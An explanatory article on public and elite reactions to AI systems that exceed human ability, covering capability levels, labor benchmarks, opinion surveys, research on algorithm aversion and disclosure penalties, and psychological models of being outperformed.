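# Public and elite reactions to AI systems that exceed human ability

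## What it means for AI to exceed human ability, and whose reactions matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) exceeds human ability when a computer system performs a task better than people do. Calculators did so long ago, and hardly anyone objected. Chess programs passed the best human players around the turn of the century, and programs for the board game Go followed in the 2010s. Since then, general-purpose models, which take instructions in ordinary language and can attempt almost anything a person does at a computer, have overtaken skilled people at one kind of work after another. Some people hand their work to these systems, some study them to improve their own skills, and some try to keep them out of their profession. Governments ask which country will have them first.

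People disagree about how to respond partly because they disagree about what has happened. The phrase "better than humans" leaves out which humans and how many tasks.

### Better than whom, and at what

A chess program that beats the average adult may still lose to any decent club player, and one that beats the club player may lose to the world champion. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, turned this observation into a scale. They wanted to clarify discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a much-disputed term for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Later work, such as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still builds on their scale. It has five levels of performance above "no AI", shown here with their examples of systems that do one kind of task.

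| Level | How well the system performs | Single-task examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | at least as well as the median skilled adult | voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | at the 90th percentile of skilled adults or above | grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | at the 99th percentile of skilled adults or above | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
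| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English essays is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English, and a system that reads X-rays would be compared with people who can read X-rays. So a system rated "competent" at reading X-rays can be far better than the average person, who cannot read them at all. For most purposes three levels are enough: better than the average person, better than a working professional, and better than the best person alive. Only the top level is "superhuman", and the term describes performance at a defined task. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's leading scientists can, but that is not evidence of its ability to do anything else.

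The labels are approximate even among the people who use them most. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one level below the top. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same laboratory with two of the same authors, cites AlphaGo as superhuman in a single domain. This difference matters little in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious about anyone's exact placement of a system.

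Breadth is harder to measure than performance. Morris and colleagues sort systems into narrow and general, and rate a general system by the minimum it achieves on most intellectual tasks, so a general system rated only competent may still be superhuman at a few things. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that two categories are too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. For the study of reactions, they seem to be right. A translator may not care whether the program that translates better than she does can also do tax returns. Her daughter, who is choosing what to study, has good reason to care, and the difference between five such tasks and five hundred matters more to her than whether a system counts as "general".

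Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at the far end of the range. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that, in virtually every field, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They specify the year because people can do more with better tools, including AI, so a comparison with humans has to fix which tools the humans may use.

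A system can also do more than its users get from it. Morris and colleagues judged the image generator DALL-E 2 to be at expert level in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most people could not write the instructions that produced its best work. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI has surpassed illustrators even when both report their own experience accurately.

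### Where AI stood in December 2026

The evidence for the lowest rung is now strong. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the aim. Its makers tested it on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The median covers only people who finished the level, so if anything the comparison favors the humans. The model's best score was 99.9% when the test preserved its hidden working from one move to the next, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. ARC Prize does not call the result AGI because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and clear endings.

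The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most informative measure for comparing AI with professionals. It uses 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses, along with the work a human professional produced for each. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a model that operates a computer and works through many steps on its own, receives the same brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it is at least as good. The index is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work meets this standard.

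In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By the middle of 2026 the best score was 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center, which helped create the index, had also improved the conditions by having a second agent criticize the first one's drafts and letting each project run for up to 24 hours. Some of the rise therefore came from these changes rather than from better models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives a score of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

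In a little over a year, the best AI went from almost never matching a freelancer to matching or beating one on two projects in five. It still fell short on the other three, and it was compared with experienced freelancers, not the best in the trade. The index also omits physical work and projects that require dealing with other people. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take humans longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing a piece of music.

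The highest level of ability is easiest to recognize when AI solves a problem that nobody had been able to solve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model, which the company sells under both names, solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis made with Claude on November 20.

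Yet Fable 5.2 did not meet the standard that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sets for its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its daily work and that all of them fell short, including the two that led its general index of AI capability. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls this condition "jagged AGI." *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as a system as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and finds Fable 5.2 almost there, with gaps that are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

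This unevenness is not new. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compared the models of that time with a well-educated adult and found them narrower overall but far ahead on some specific tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then but remain uneven. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues similarly described current AI as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. They add that a digital system has advantages over any skilled person because its owner can speed it up and run as many identical copies as the hardware allows. A system that can do a job well can therefore fill many such jobs at once.

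### The public and the elites

Elites here are people with unusual influence over a field or a country, such as leading experts, company executives, government officials, and religious and intellectual leaders. The term does not imply praise. The public is everyone else. Influence is nearly always limited to particular subjects, so most members of an elite are part of the public on other subjects.

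Mollick's own trial of Fable 5.2 is a good example. He told the model to start a business, and it screened 22 ideas and settled on a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were about to fund. Mollick could judge this plan as an expert, because he teaches entrepreneurship and has hundreds of other plans to compare it with. He wrote that it would have impressed him as the work of a team of his MBA students. He also asked the model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found the first version accurate and joyless, asked for changes, and checked the facts himself and with the help of other AI systems. Any careful reader would do the same, so his verdict on the course is that of an interested layman, even if many people read it.

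The distinction between elites and the public matters because the two groups can respond in different ways. A tournament director can admit or ban a program, and a minister can license one. Members of the public can buy, vote, complain, or quietly stop using something. Those who stand to lose are the incumbents, the people or institutions that held the leading position before a newcomer arrived, and they are not always elites. A hand weaver in a town without power looms, for example, was an incumbent with little status. Some members of an elite, such as the head of an AI company, may have no position to defend against AI.

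### Acceptance, resistance and rivalry

Acceptance covers three kinds of behavior that are easily confused: letting the better performer take part, learning from it, and relying on it. A chess club may let members study with a program but forbid its use during games. A student may rely on a model for every essay and learn nothing from it. Acceptance is also different from admitting that the machine is better, a belief people can hold while doing all they can to oppose it.

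Resistance means trying to stop, limit or exclude the better performer. Rivalry means trying to match or beat the better performer, or somebody else who has it. A company that buys the best model because its competitor did accepts the model but competes with the other company.

One person can use AI, oppose it and compete with it in the same week. One Remote Labor Index project is a commission to redesign an engagement ring around a differently cut stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. The Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models but still unprofessional on close inspection, because the prongs that hold the stone were crude. A freelance designer who lives on such commissions might use a model for her first sketches, because it is fast and her clients are impatient. She might also sign a petition asking her freelance platform to keep AI-made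 portfolios out of its listings, and spend her evenings practicing fine prong work, where she can still do better than the model. Each of these is a reasonable response to her position, but a survey question about whether she is for or against AI would reveal very little about her views.

### Earlier cases of being outdone

People were being outperformed long before AI, and three kinds of earlier case resemble it in different ways. Human newcomers, such as immigrant students who outscore the children of established families, are outsiders who win under rules the incumbents wrote. When machines such as the power loom replaced skills, abilities that took years to acquire suddenly lost their market value, and the gains went first to the machines' owners. When a rival state pulls ahead, the state left behind cannot simply decline to compete, because its rival's lead may become power over it.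 The parallels are limited because none of these newcomers, machines or states surpassed people at many kinds of work at once.

### What people are reacting to

Even when a person clearly resists an AI system, it is still unclear whether they object to its superior ability, the people who own it, or its side effects. Morris and colleagues include all three among the risks of more capable and more independent AI: a "decline of human exceptionalism", the concentration of power, and the loss of skills in people who rely on AI too much.

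*Keep the Future Human* (2023) is a fairly pure example of a reaction to ability. The essay argues against building AGI and superintelligence and proposes that developers build other kinds of AI instead, so its objection is based on how much a system can do. By contrast, someone might welcome the same model from a public university but not want a handful of companies to control it. A teacher might object to neither the model nor the company and only want her pupils to go on learning to write.

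One way to distinguish these people is to ask what would satisfy them. A less capable system would satisfy the first, and a different owner would satisfy the second. The teacher might accept a rule about homework. In practice, people have mixed motives and do not always state the strongest one. For example, a professional body whose members fear for their incomes may well find it easier to talk about quality.

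## When people accept that a machine performs better and rely on it

Suppose a program now predicts frost better than a fruit grower who has always used her own judgment. Before this makes any difference to her orchard, she has to notice how the program's forecasts turn out, believe that it is better and has not just had a lucky month, and value the improvement enough to give up her own method. She then has to rely on it, which on a cold evening means leaving the heaters off because the program predicts no frost.

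People can stop at any of these steps or skip some. Nearly a third of employed Americans say their job requires them to use AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, and a worker can meet that requirement while thinking the tool is useless.

### Noticing

People often mistake good machine work for human work. In late 2024 the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones humans had made. More than 11,000 people responded. The median respondent got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and the two pictures that people most often named as their favorite were both AI-generated.

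In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) looked in these answers for a link between liking a picture and believing a person made it. Respondents called their own favorite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made only 54.6% of the time. The link appeared for all 50 pictures, including the AI-generated ones. The respondents most hostile to AI art chose AI-made favorites less often than its warmest supporters did (47% against 60%), but in every group at least a third of respondents picked an AI-made favorite and believed a human had made it. These respondents preferred an AI-made picture to two dozen well-regarded human ones, but because they thought a person had made it, they learned nothing about AI from the choice.

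The link could run in either direction. People may reason that a picture that moves them must have been made by a person, or they may enjoy a picture more once they have decided that a person made it. Chen and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote each one. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human, even though they rated the AI's poems higher overall. Because the ratings came before the guesses, this result fits the first explanation better, but readers may have begun to suspect who the author was while reading.

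Regular use of AI does not seem to make people much better informed about it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for the public as a whole.

### Believing

Even an expert can misjudge a machine, as Lee Sedol did when he expected to beat AlphaGo, and most people never get such a clear test. A survey by Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup offers some of the best evidence on what Americans believe about AI's ability. For the latest round, Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 U.S. adults from May 4 to 11, 2026. *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (Marken and Nicola) reported the 2023 round, which drew on 5,458 adults.

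The 2023 and 2026 rounds of the survey both asked how well AI does certain tasks compared with a person. In 2023, according to Fox News, 68% thought AI was worse at driving them somewhere, 62% at giving medical advice, and 69% at recommending whom a company should hire. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that by 2026 the share answering "worse" had fallen by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. That leaves roughly 61% for driving and 57% for medical advice. Opinion on hiring had hardly changed.

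Americans are slowly coming to see AI as an equal at some tasks, but very few have come to see it as superior. Most of those who stopped answering "worse" now say AI does the task about as well as a person. The share answering "better" rose only for help with homework or studying, from 26% to 29%.

Even this may overstate how many people have made up their minds. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI and found that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one. Some people may choose "about as well", the middle answer here, because they have no idea. The question also doesn't specify which AI or which person to compare. Someone who thinks AI gives worse medical advice may be right about the comparison she has in mind, such as a free chatbot against her own doctor of twenty years.

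The survey also asked what AI does to society, and here opinion has turned against it since 2025.

| Share of U.S. adults who say that | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good (ages 18 to 29) | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| AI will reduce the number of U.S. jobs within ten years | 75% | 73% | 79% |

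Only 9% of Americans said in 2026 that AI does more good than harm, and 52% said it does equal amounts of each. Between 2023 and 2026, as beliefs about AI's ability changed, the share seeing more harm than good fell and then rose back to almost exactly where it began. This trend does not support the conclusion that Americans like AI less the better they think it performs.

The share of young adults with negative views of AI rose by 17 points between 2023 and 2026, while the share among all adults barely changed, so older adults taken together must have become slightly less negative. In the last year, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%, and the share who expect AI to create jobs on balance fell from 14% to 5%. More people of every age say they know about AI than in earlier years, but knowing about it has not made them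 comfortable with it.

### Valuing

People can accept that a machine's work is as good as a human's and still want it less. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 49% of Americans took a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements and 19% took a positive one. Those with a negative view may have been judging the quality of the ads they had seen. To separate quality from origin, researchers give everyone the same work and change only who they say made it.

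Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people, published as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Readers rated a piece lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*, an account from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty. The penalty seemed to come from a sense that the work was less authentic. The experiments ran between March 2023 and June 2024, so readers had the ChatGPT of those years in mind.

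People respond to pictures in a similar way. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), finds that knowing AI was used has a small negative effect on what viewers perceive and feel, and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they find in a work. The results varied widely with the viewers' age and the style of art, and the paper concludes that the bias is probably not a fixed part of how people respond to art.

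People can give a lower rating without losing money or time. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people would act on such a rating. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. They led half to believe that Brown had written it and told the other half that ChatGPT had. The story stopped partway through, and to read the end, participants could give up part of a fifty-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes copying out text.

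Readers who were told that ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than other readers did. Yet they offered about as much work and money for the ending, with average money offers within a fifth of a cent of each other. More than a third of all participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but still made no clear difference to what they offered.

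The ratings may therefore partly express a principle that people do not apply when they want to know how a story ends. But Abel and Johnson asked for offers only after readers were well into the story, and a label could still discourage people from starting one. It is also reasonable to care about who made something. People pay more for handmade goods that work no better than factory ones, and authenticity is one of the qualities they turn to when they redefine what is distinctively human.

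### Relying

Use of AI has grown without a matching rise in trust. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of U.S. adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share choosing one of the two highest levels of trust in AI went from 22% to 21% in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). But using a chatbot is a loose form of reliance, since the user can ignore the answer. Psychologists have mostly studied a stricter form, testing whether people follow a machine's judgment when they could follow a human's.

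The best-known evidence that people don't always rely on a better machine is a 2015 finding by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. People drop an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion, and the term now covers any preference for a human judgment over a more accurate algorithm's. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes the finding as people judging a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Experience can therefore mislead people about which to rely on. A fruit grower whose forecasting program is wrong one night in ten will eventually see it fail. If she then goes back to her own judgment, which is wrong one night in five, she will lose more fruit.

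Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore seemed to find the opposite. Their participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation. The two results can be reconciled. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes appreciation as people's response when they have not seen the algorithm err, and aversion as the loss of trust once they have. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) adds that the appreciation appeared in numerical predictions, where many people may expect a computer to do well. Experts, who also have the most to lose from a better machine, are a partial exception. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among specialists in the field concerned.

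In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 situations, such as cancer diagnosis, in which people might prefer either AI or a human. Coders rated whether people see AI as more capable than humans at each task and whether the task seems to need personal treatment. The researchers predicted that people would prefer AI only if they saw it as more capable and saw no need for personal treatment.

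The results fit the prediction. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Everywhere else, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50. If one group rated an AI adviser, another rated a human, and the ratings followed a bell curve, a preference of 0.27 for AI would put the AI's average rating above about 61% of the ratings of the human. A preference of 0.50 for humans would put it below about 69% of them.

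The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the situations into four groups. The figures here leave out eight extreme results. A positive number means people preferred AI.

| Do people see AI as more capable? | Does the task seem to need personal treatment? | Average preference for AI | Range expected for 80% of similar studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +0.27 | −0.14 to +0.67 |
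| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to +0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to +0.17 |

MIT Sloan (2025), the business school of one of the researchers, uses skin cancer diagnosis as an example of a task where people often prefer a human even if AI is more accurate. A patient with a mole that has changed shape might at first doubt that a program can diagnose it as well as a dermatologist, and also want someone who will consider his skin, his family and his years of working outdoors. This puts him in the third row, where people prefer humans. If the clinic then proves to him with figures that the program misses fewer cancers, he moves up to the second row, where the average preference for humans is no weaker. He still thinks the program will ignore his individual circumstances.

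To get him to the top row, the clinic would also have to convince him that, for this purpose, a photograph is enough. A laboratory manager who needs to sort ten thousand anonymous images overnight may start there. She is considering the same program, but nobody in the pictures is waiting for her to understand them. (The averages come from different studies of different tasks, so they cannot predict how far any one patient would change his mind.)

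The first condition is about what people believe, so a program's true accuracy matters only if they have heard of it and accept it. The condition also requires them to think AI is more capable than humans, and most of the Americans who changed their minds in Gallup's survey came to think only that it performs "about as well". If the rule is right, that opinion is not enough to make them prefer AI, even for an impersonal task such as predicting share prices.

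There are reasons to apply the rule cautiously. The ranges in the table are wide, and some studies should find a preference for humans even in the most favorable group. The articles in the analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about people who have since used a capable chatbot every day. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, the opposite of the pattern among Abel and Johnson's readers. A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people and shows a smaller overall aversion of 0.21. They describe consumers' resistance as changing rapidly and often an artifact of how researchers study it.

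### What colleagues think

At work, other people can see who uses AI, and they may think less of those who do. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to judge them as less competent and less motivated for using AI at work, and observers did judge AI users that way. The experiments often compared using AI with getting help from another source, so observers were not simply objecting to help. The same researchers' earlier summary, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes a hiring task with real incentives in which people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

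Scott Claessens, Pierce Veitch and Jim Everett found that people who used AI for social tasks drew much more criticism than those who used it for practical ones such as writing code, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. A wedding speech, unlike a spreadsheet, is supposed to show that the speaker cares. But Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, found that programmers are also judged for using AI. They gave reviewers identical code and told some of them that the engineer had used AI. Those reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

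*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed their use of AI lost some of their audience's trust, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Many users also disapprove somewhat of their own AI use. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of users at least sometimes felt they were being lazy when using a language model, and 39% sometimes felt they were cheating.

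These opinions can make people worse at their jobs. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorize images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. An HR specialist would review the results and help decide who got a second job at double the rate. The specialist saw each worker's percentage of correct final answers and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. Every worker knew what the specialist would see about them, and that the specialist had instructions to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

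Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent slightly longer on their first answers without getting more of them right. Almog told them that the specialist knew about their strong records, but this did not help. They seemed most afraid of looking unsure of their own judgment. More than twice as many asked for the public feedback on their profiles to mention confidence in their judgment when it would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average.

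The penalty for using AI may weaken as its use becomes common. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of coworkers, argues that once nearly everyone uses AI, using it reveals less about a person, and colleagues pay more attention to what the person produces with it.

### Whether the distrust is reasonable

Much of the preference for humans over machines looks like prejudice, but some of it may be good sense. A person who cannot check an answer, and has nobody to hold responsible if it is wrong, has a reason to prefer a human even when the machine is more accurate on average. She may not know the machine is more accurate, and the average may not apply to her case.

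The objection has support on the question of checking. *Verification Without Distrust* points out that in many settings where a program advises on a decision, nobody can check the advice before the decision has to be made, whereas a chatbot user can often look a fact up. The fruit grower is in between. She cannot check tonight's forecast in advance, but she will know by morning whether it was right, and after a winter she will have a record. A patient with one mole never gets a record of his own. If people distrust AI because they lack such evidence, supplying it should increase their trust. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reviews experiments in which accuracy figures did increase people's trust in an AI system, and in one comparison they did so more reliably than making the system easier to interpret.

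It is harder to hold someone responsible for an AI's errors, though courts have begun to do so. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a 2026 German case about Google's AI-written search summaries. Google argued that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, but the court rejected this defense and held the company liable for false answers. Accountability may also explain why people demand more accuracy from AI at work than in private life, where they answer only to themselves. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) found this difference but did not test the reasons for it.

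The objection does not apply to every case. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* notes that people often reject an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate and lose money by refusing it. In later work, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Making a slight change does not let users check the answer, so they probably wanted some control. The objection applies even less to the labeling experiments, because readers have the whole story in front of them and nothing in it needs checking.

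Almog's second job comes closest to a direct test. He asked returning workers to rate one another, showed them each person's accuracy and use of AI in the first job, and paid them according to their eventual partner's accuracy. Although a person had made every final choice, the raters penalized three additional AI recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer. The next job came with the same AI, and workers who held back from using it in the first job had done worse. This weakens the argument for preferring a worker who reaches the same score with less help because she has more skill of her own.

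The objection is most persuasive for decisions that can change someone's life. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. An accountable human could still be in charge if AI only assisted, and 34% would accept that for hiring and 26% for parole. About half would not allow AI in such decisions at all. Some of them may suspect that the human would just approve whatever the AI recommended. There is some support for this suspicion, because *Beyond Predictions* also cites evidence that people who trust AI too much can do worse than they or the AI would have done alone.

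## Why being outperformed threatens people

People can accept that a machine is better than they are and feel worse for it. The freelancers in Almog's experiment gave up accuracy, apparently because they did not want to look unsure of their own judgment. Psychologists have studied the discomfort of being outperformed by another person for decades, and their work helps predict who will mind a machine's success and who will enjoy it.

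### How another person's success becomes pride or pain

In his 1988 self-evaluation maintenance model, the psychologist Abraham Tesser assumed that people want to think well of themselves and that other people's successes can raise or lower their self-esteem. The effect depends on how well the other person performs, how close that person is, and how relevant the skill is to one's sense of self. Closeness can come from family ties, friendship, or similarity, such as having the same job.

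Performance and closeness determine how strong the reaction is, and relevance determines whether it is pleasant. Suppose a woman's brother wins a piano competition. If she is an accountant who never learned to play, she shares in his success, a process Tesser called reflection. If she is a pianist who went out in the first round, she compares his playing with her own, and her self-esteem falls. Both reactions would be weaker if a stranger had won. Closeness and performance multiply, so if either is near zero, there is little reaction.

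This implies that people should sometimes help a friend less than a stranger. Tesser and Smith tested the idea in 1980 with a word-guessing game for groups of two pairs of male friends. While one man guessed, the others chose how easy to make his clues. The researchers told half the groups that the game measured verbal skill and leadership, and the rest that it measured nothing important. The men helped a stranger more than a friend in 10 of 13 sessions when the game seemed important, and helped the friend more in 10 of 13 when it did not. Luck alone would produce a split that lopsided in the predicted direction about one time in twenty, so the two results together are decent evidence, though from very few people.

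The pianist has several ways to feel better. She can distance herself from her brother and see him only at holidays. She can care less about the piano and decide that she was always more of a teacher. Or she can narrow the gap in their performance by practicing or by hiding his sheet music before the next competition.

### A mathematician and a bus driver

Suppose that a number theorist and a bus driver both hear that Levent Alpöge has used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The driver has never thought of herself as someone who proves theorems, so the model predicts no pain. She may feel some pride if she is close to someone involved, such as a niece who works at Anthropic. Otherwise, she will probably find the news interesting and soon forget it.

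Few skills are more relevant to the number theorist than finding proofs. According to the model, he would be hurt if a colleague had found this one by hand, and more so if they had been students together. When a machine finds it, his reaction depends largely on how close he considers the machine to himself. If he thinks of Claude as a tool, like a telescope, he has nobody to compare himself with and may simply be delighted to know the answer. If he thinks it does what he does, only better, he is in the same position as the pianist and can respond in the same ways. He can tell himself that nobody competes with a machine, decide that he values understanding more than being first, or learn to get proofs from AI models himself.

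He may also mind Alpöge a great deal without minding Claude at all, because Alpöge is a fellow mathematician, close to him in every sense relevant in the model, and used Claude first.

The next morning the driver's company announces driverless buses on her route. She is proudest of her thirty years without an accident, so now she is the one who is hurt, and the number theorist reads about it with mild interest. If Tesser's model is right, how people feel about an advance in AI depends a good deal on whose skill it affects. But the driver is also about to lose her wages, which the model doesn't account for.

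### Whether people compare themselves with machines

Tesser was writing about people outperformed by other people, such as a brother, not by machines. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) tested whether people compare themselves with AI at all. In most of their 11 experiments (6,801 participants in total), they showed people a joke, drawing, poem or story and said it came from either an AI or another person taking surveys online. Participants then rated how confident they were that they could do better.

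Participants were more confident when they thought an AI had written the work. For a short story, average confidence was 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 among those who credited a person. For a poem, which was by Robert Frost, it was 3.7 compared with 2.9. Confidence also affected what people did. After reading the story, 23.5% of those who credited the AI agreed to write one of their own, compared with 14.5% of those who credited a person. In another experiment, everyone wrote a cartoon caption, and people who had first seen an "AI" caption thought their own were funnier. Judges who did not know which caption each writer had seen found no difference.

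People measure themselves against machines. When Reich and Teeny collected their data in 2024 and early 2025, the comparison raised people's confidence because they assumed that AI was bad at creative work. The boost was smaller for summarizing facts, where people regarded AI as at least their equal. By the same logic, confidence should fall once people decide that AI writes better than they do.

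Losing to a machine may still hurt less than losing to a person. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found in 2019 that people preferred somebody else's job to go to a new employee rather than a robot, but preferred the robot when they imagined losing their own job. Being replaced by a robot threatened their self-worth less, although it worried them more about their economic future. This fits Tesser's model if a robot is less close than a person, since a man replaced by a younger colleague has someone very like himself to compare himself with. But the study predates ChatGPT, and today's systems may seem closer.

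### Two kinds of envy

Comparing oneself with someone better often produces envy. In 2009 Niels van de Ven, Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters distinguished benign envy, which makes people want to raise themselves to the other's level, from malicious envy, which makes them want to pull the other down. Both are unpleasant. Dutch has a separate word for each. Malicious envy is more likely when the other person's advantage seems undeserved.

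Observers can easily mistake self-interest for malicious envy. A translator who wants the law to restrict machine translation stands to keep her income, so self-interest is enough to explain her view. A maliciously envious person would want a rival to lose even if he gained nothing himself. A mathematician who hopes someone finds a fatal error in an AI's proof might be an example, unless he hopes to prove the theorem himself.

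Benign envy also has limits. People who compare themselves with someone somewhat better tend to try harder, but they tend to give up if the gap is too large. A system far beyond any human may therefore be a poor source of motivation. However, Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes an experiment in which people who heard partway through an IQ test that they were losing to a computer then got about as many answers right as before, in less time. In earlier research, losing to other people led to self-doubt and worse results. The researchers suggest that losing to a computer is more like losing a video game and has less effect on how people think others see them.

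Being outperformed by AI may motivate and discourage some people at the same time. In *To ask is human, to answer divine*, Wang and Huang describe users who are in awe of generative AI and compare themselves with it to improve and to avoid falling behind at work. They link this to both self-enhancement and the anxiety of feeling like an impostor. For example, a lawyer who asks a model to explain every step of a difficult contract may become better at her job but feel less sure that she deserves it.

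### Help that nobody asked for

Most people encounter AI in programs that offer to finish their sentences, rather than in a contest. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) studied whether such help makes people doubt themselves. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. The scenarios varied whether the worker asked for help or the helper offered it unprompted, and whether the helper was ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. The researchers then combined participants' ratings of statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" into a score for self-threat.

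| Who helped, and how | Average self-threat | Average willingness to accept the help |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, when asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| ChatGPT, when asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Taylor, unprompted | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, unprompted | 2.70 | 4.91 |

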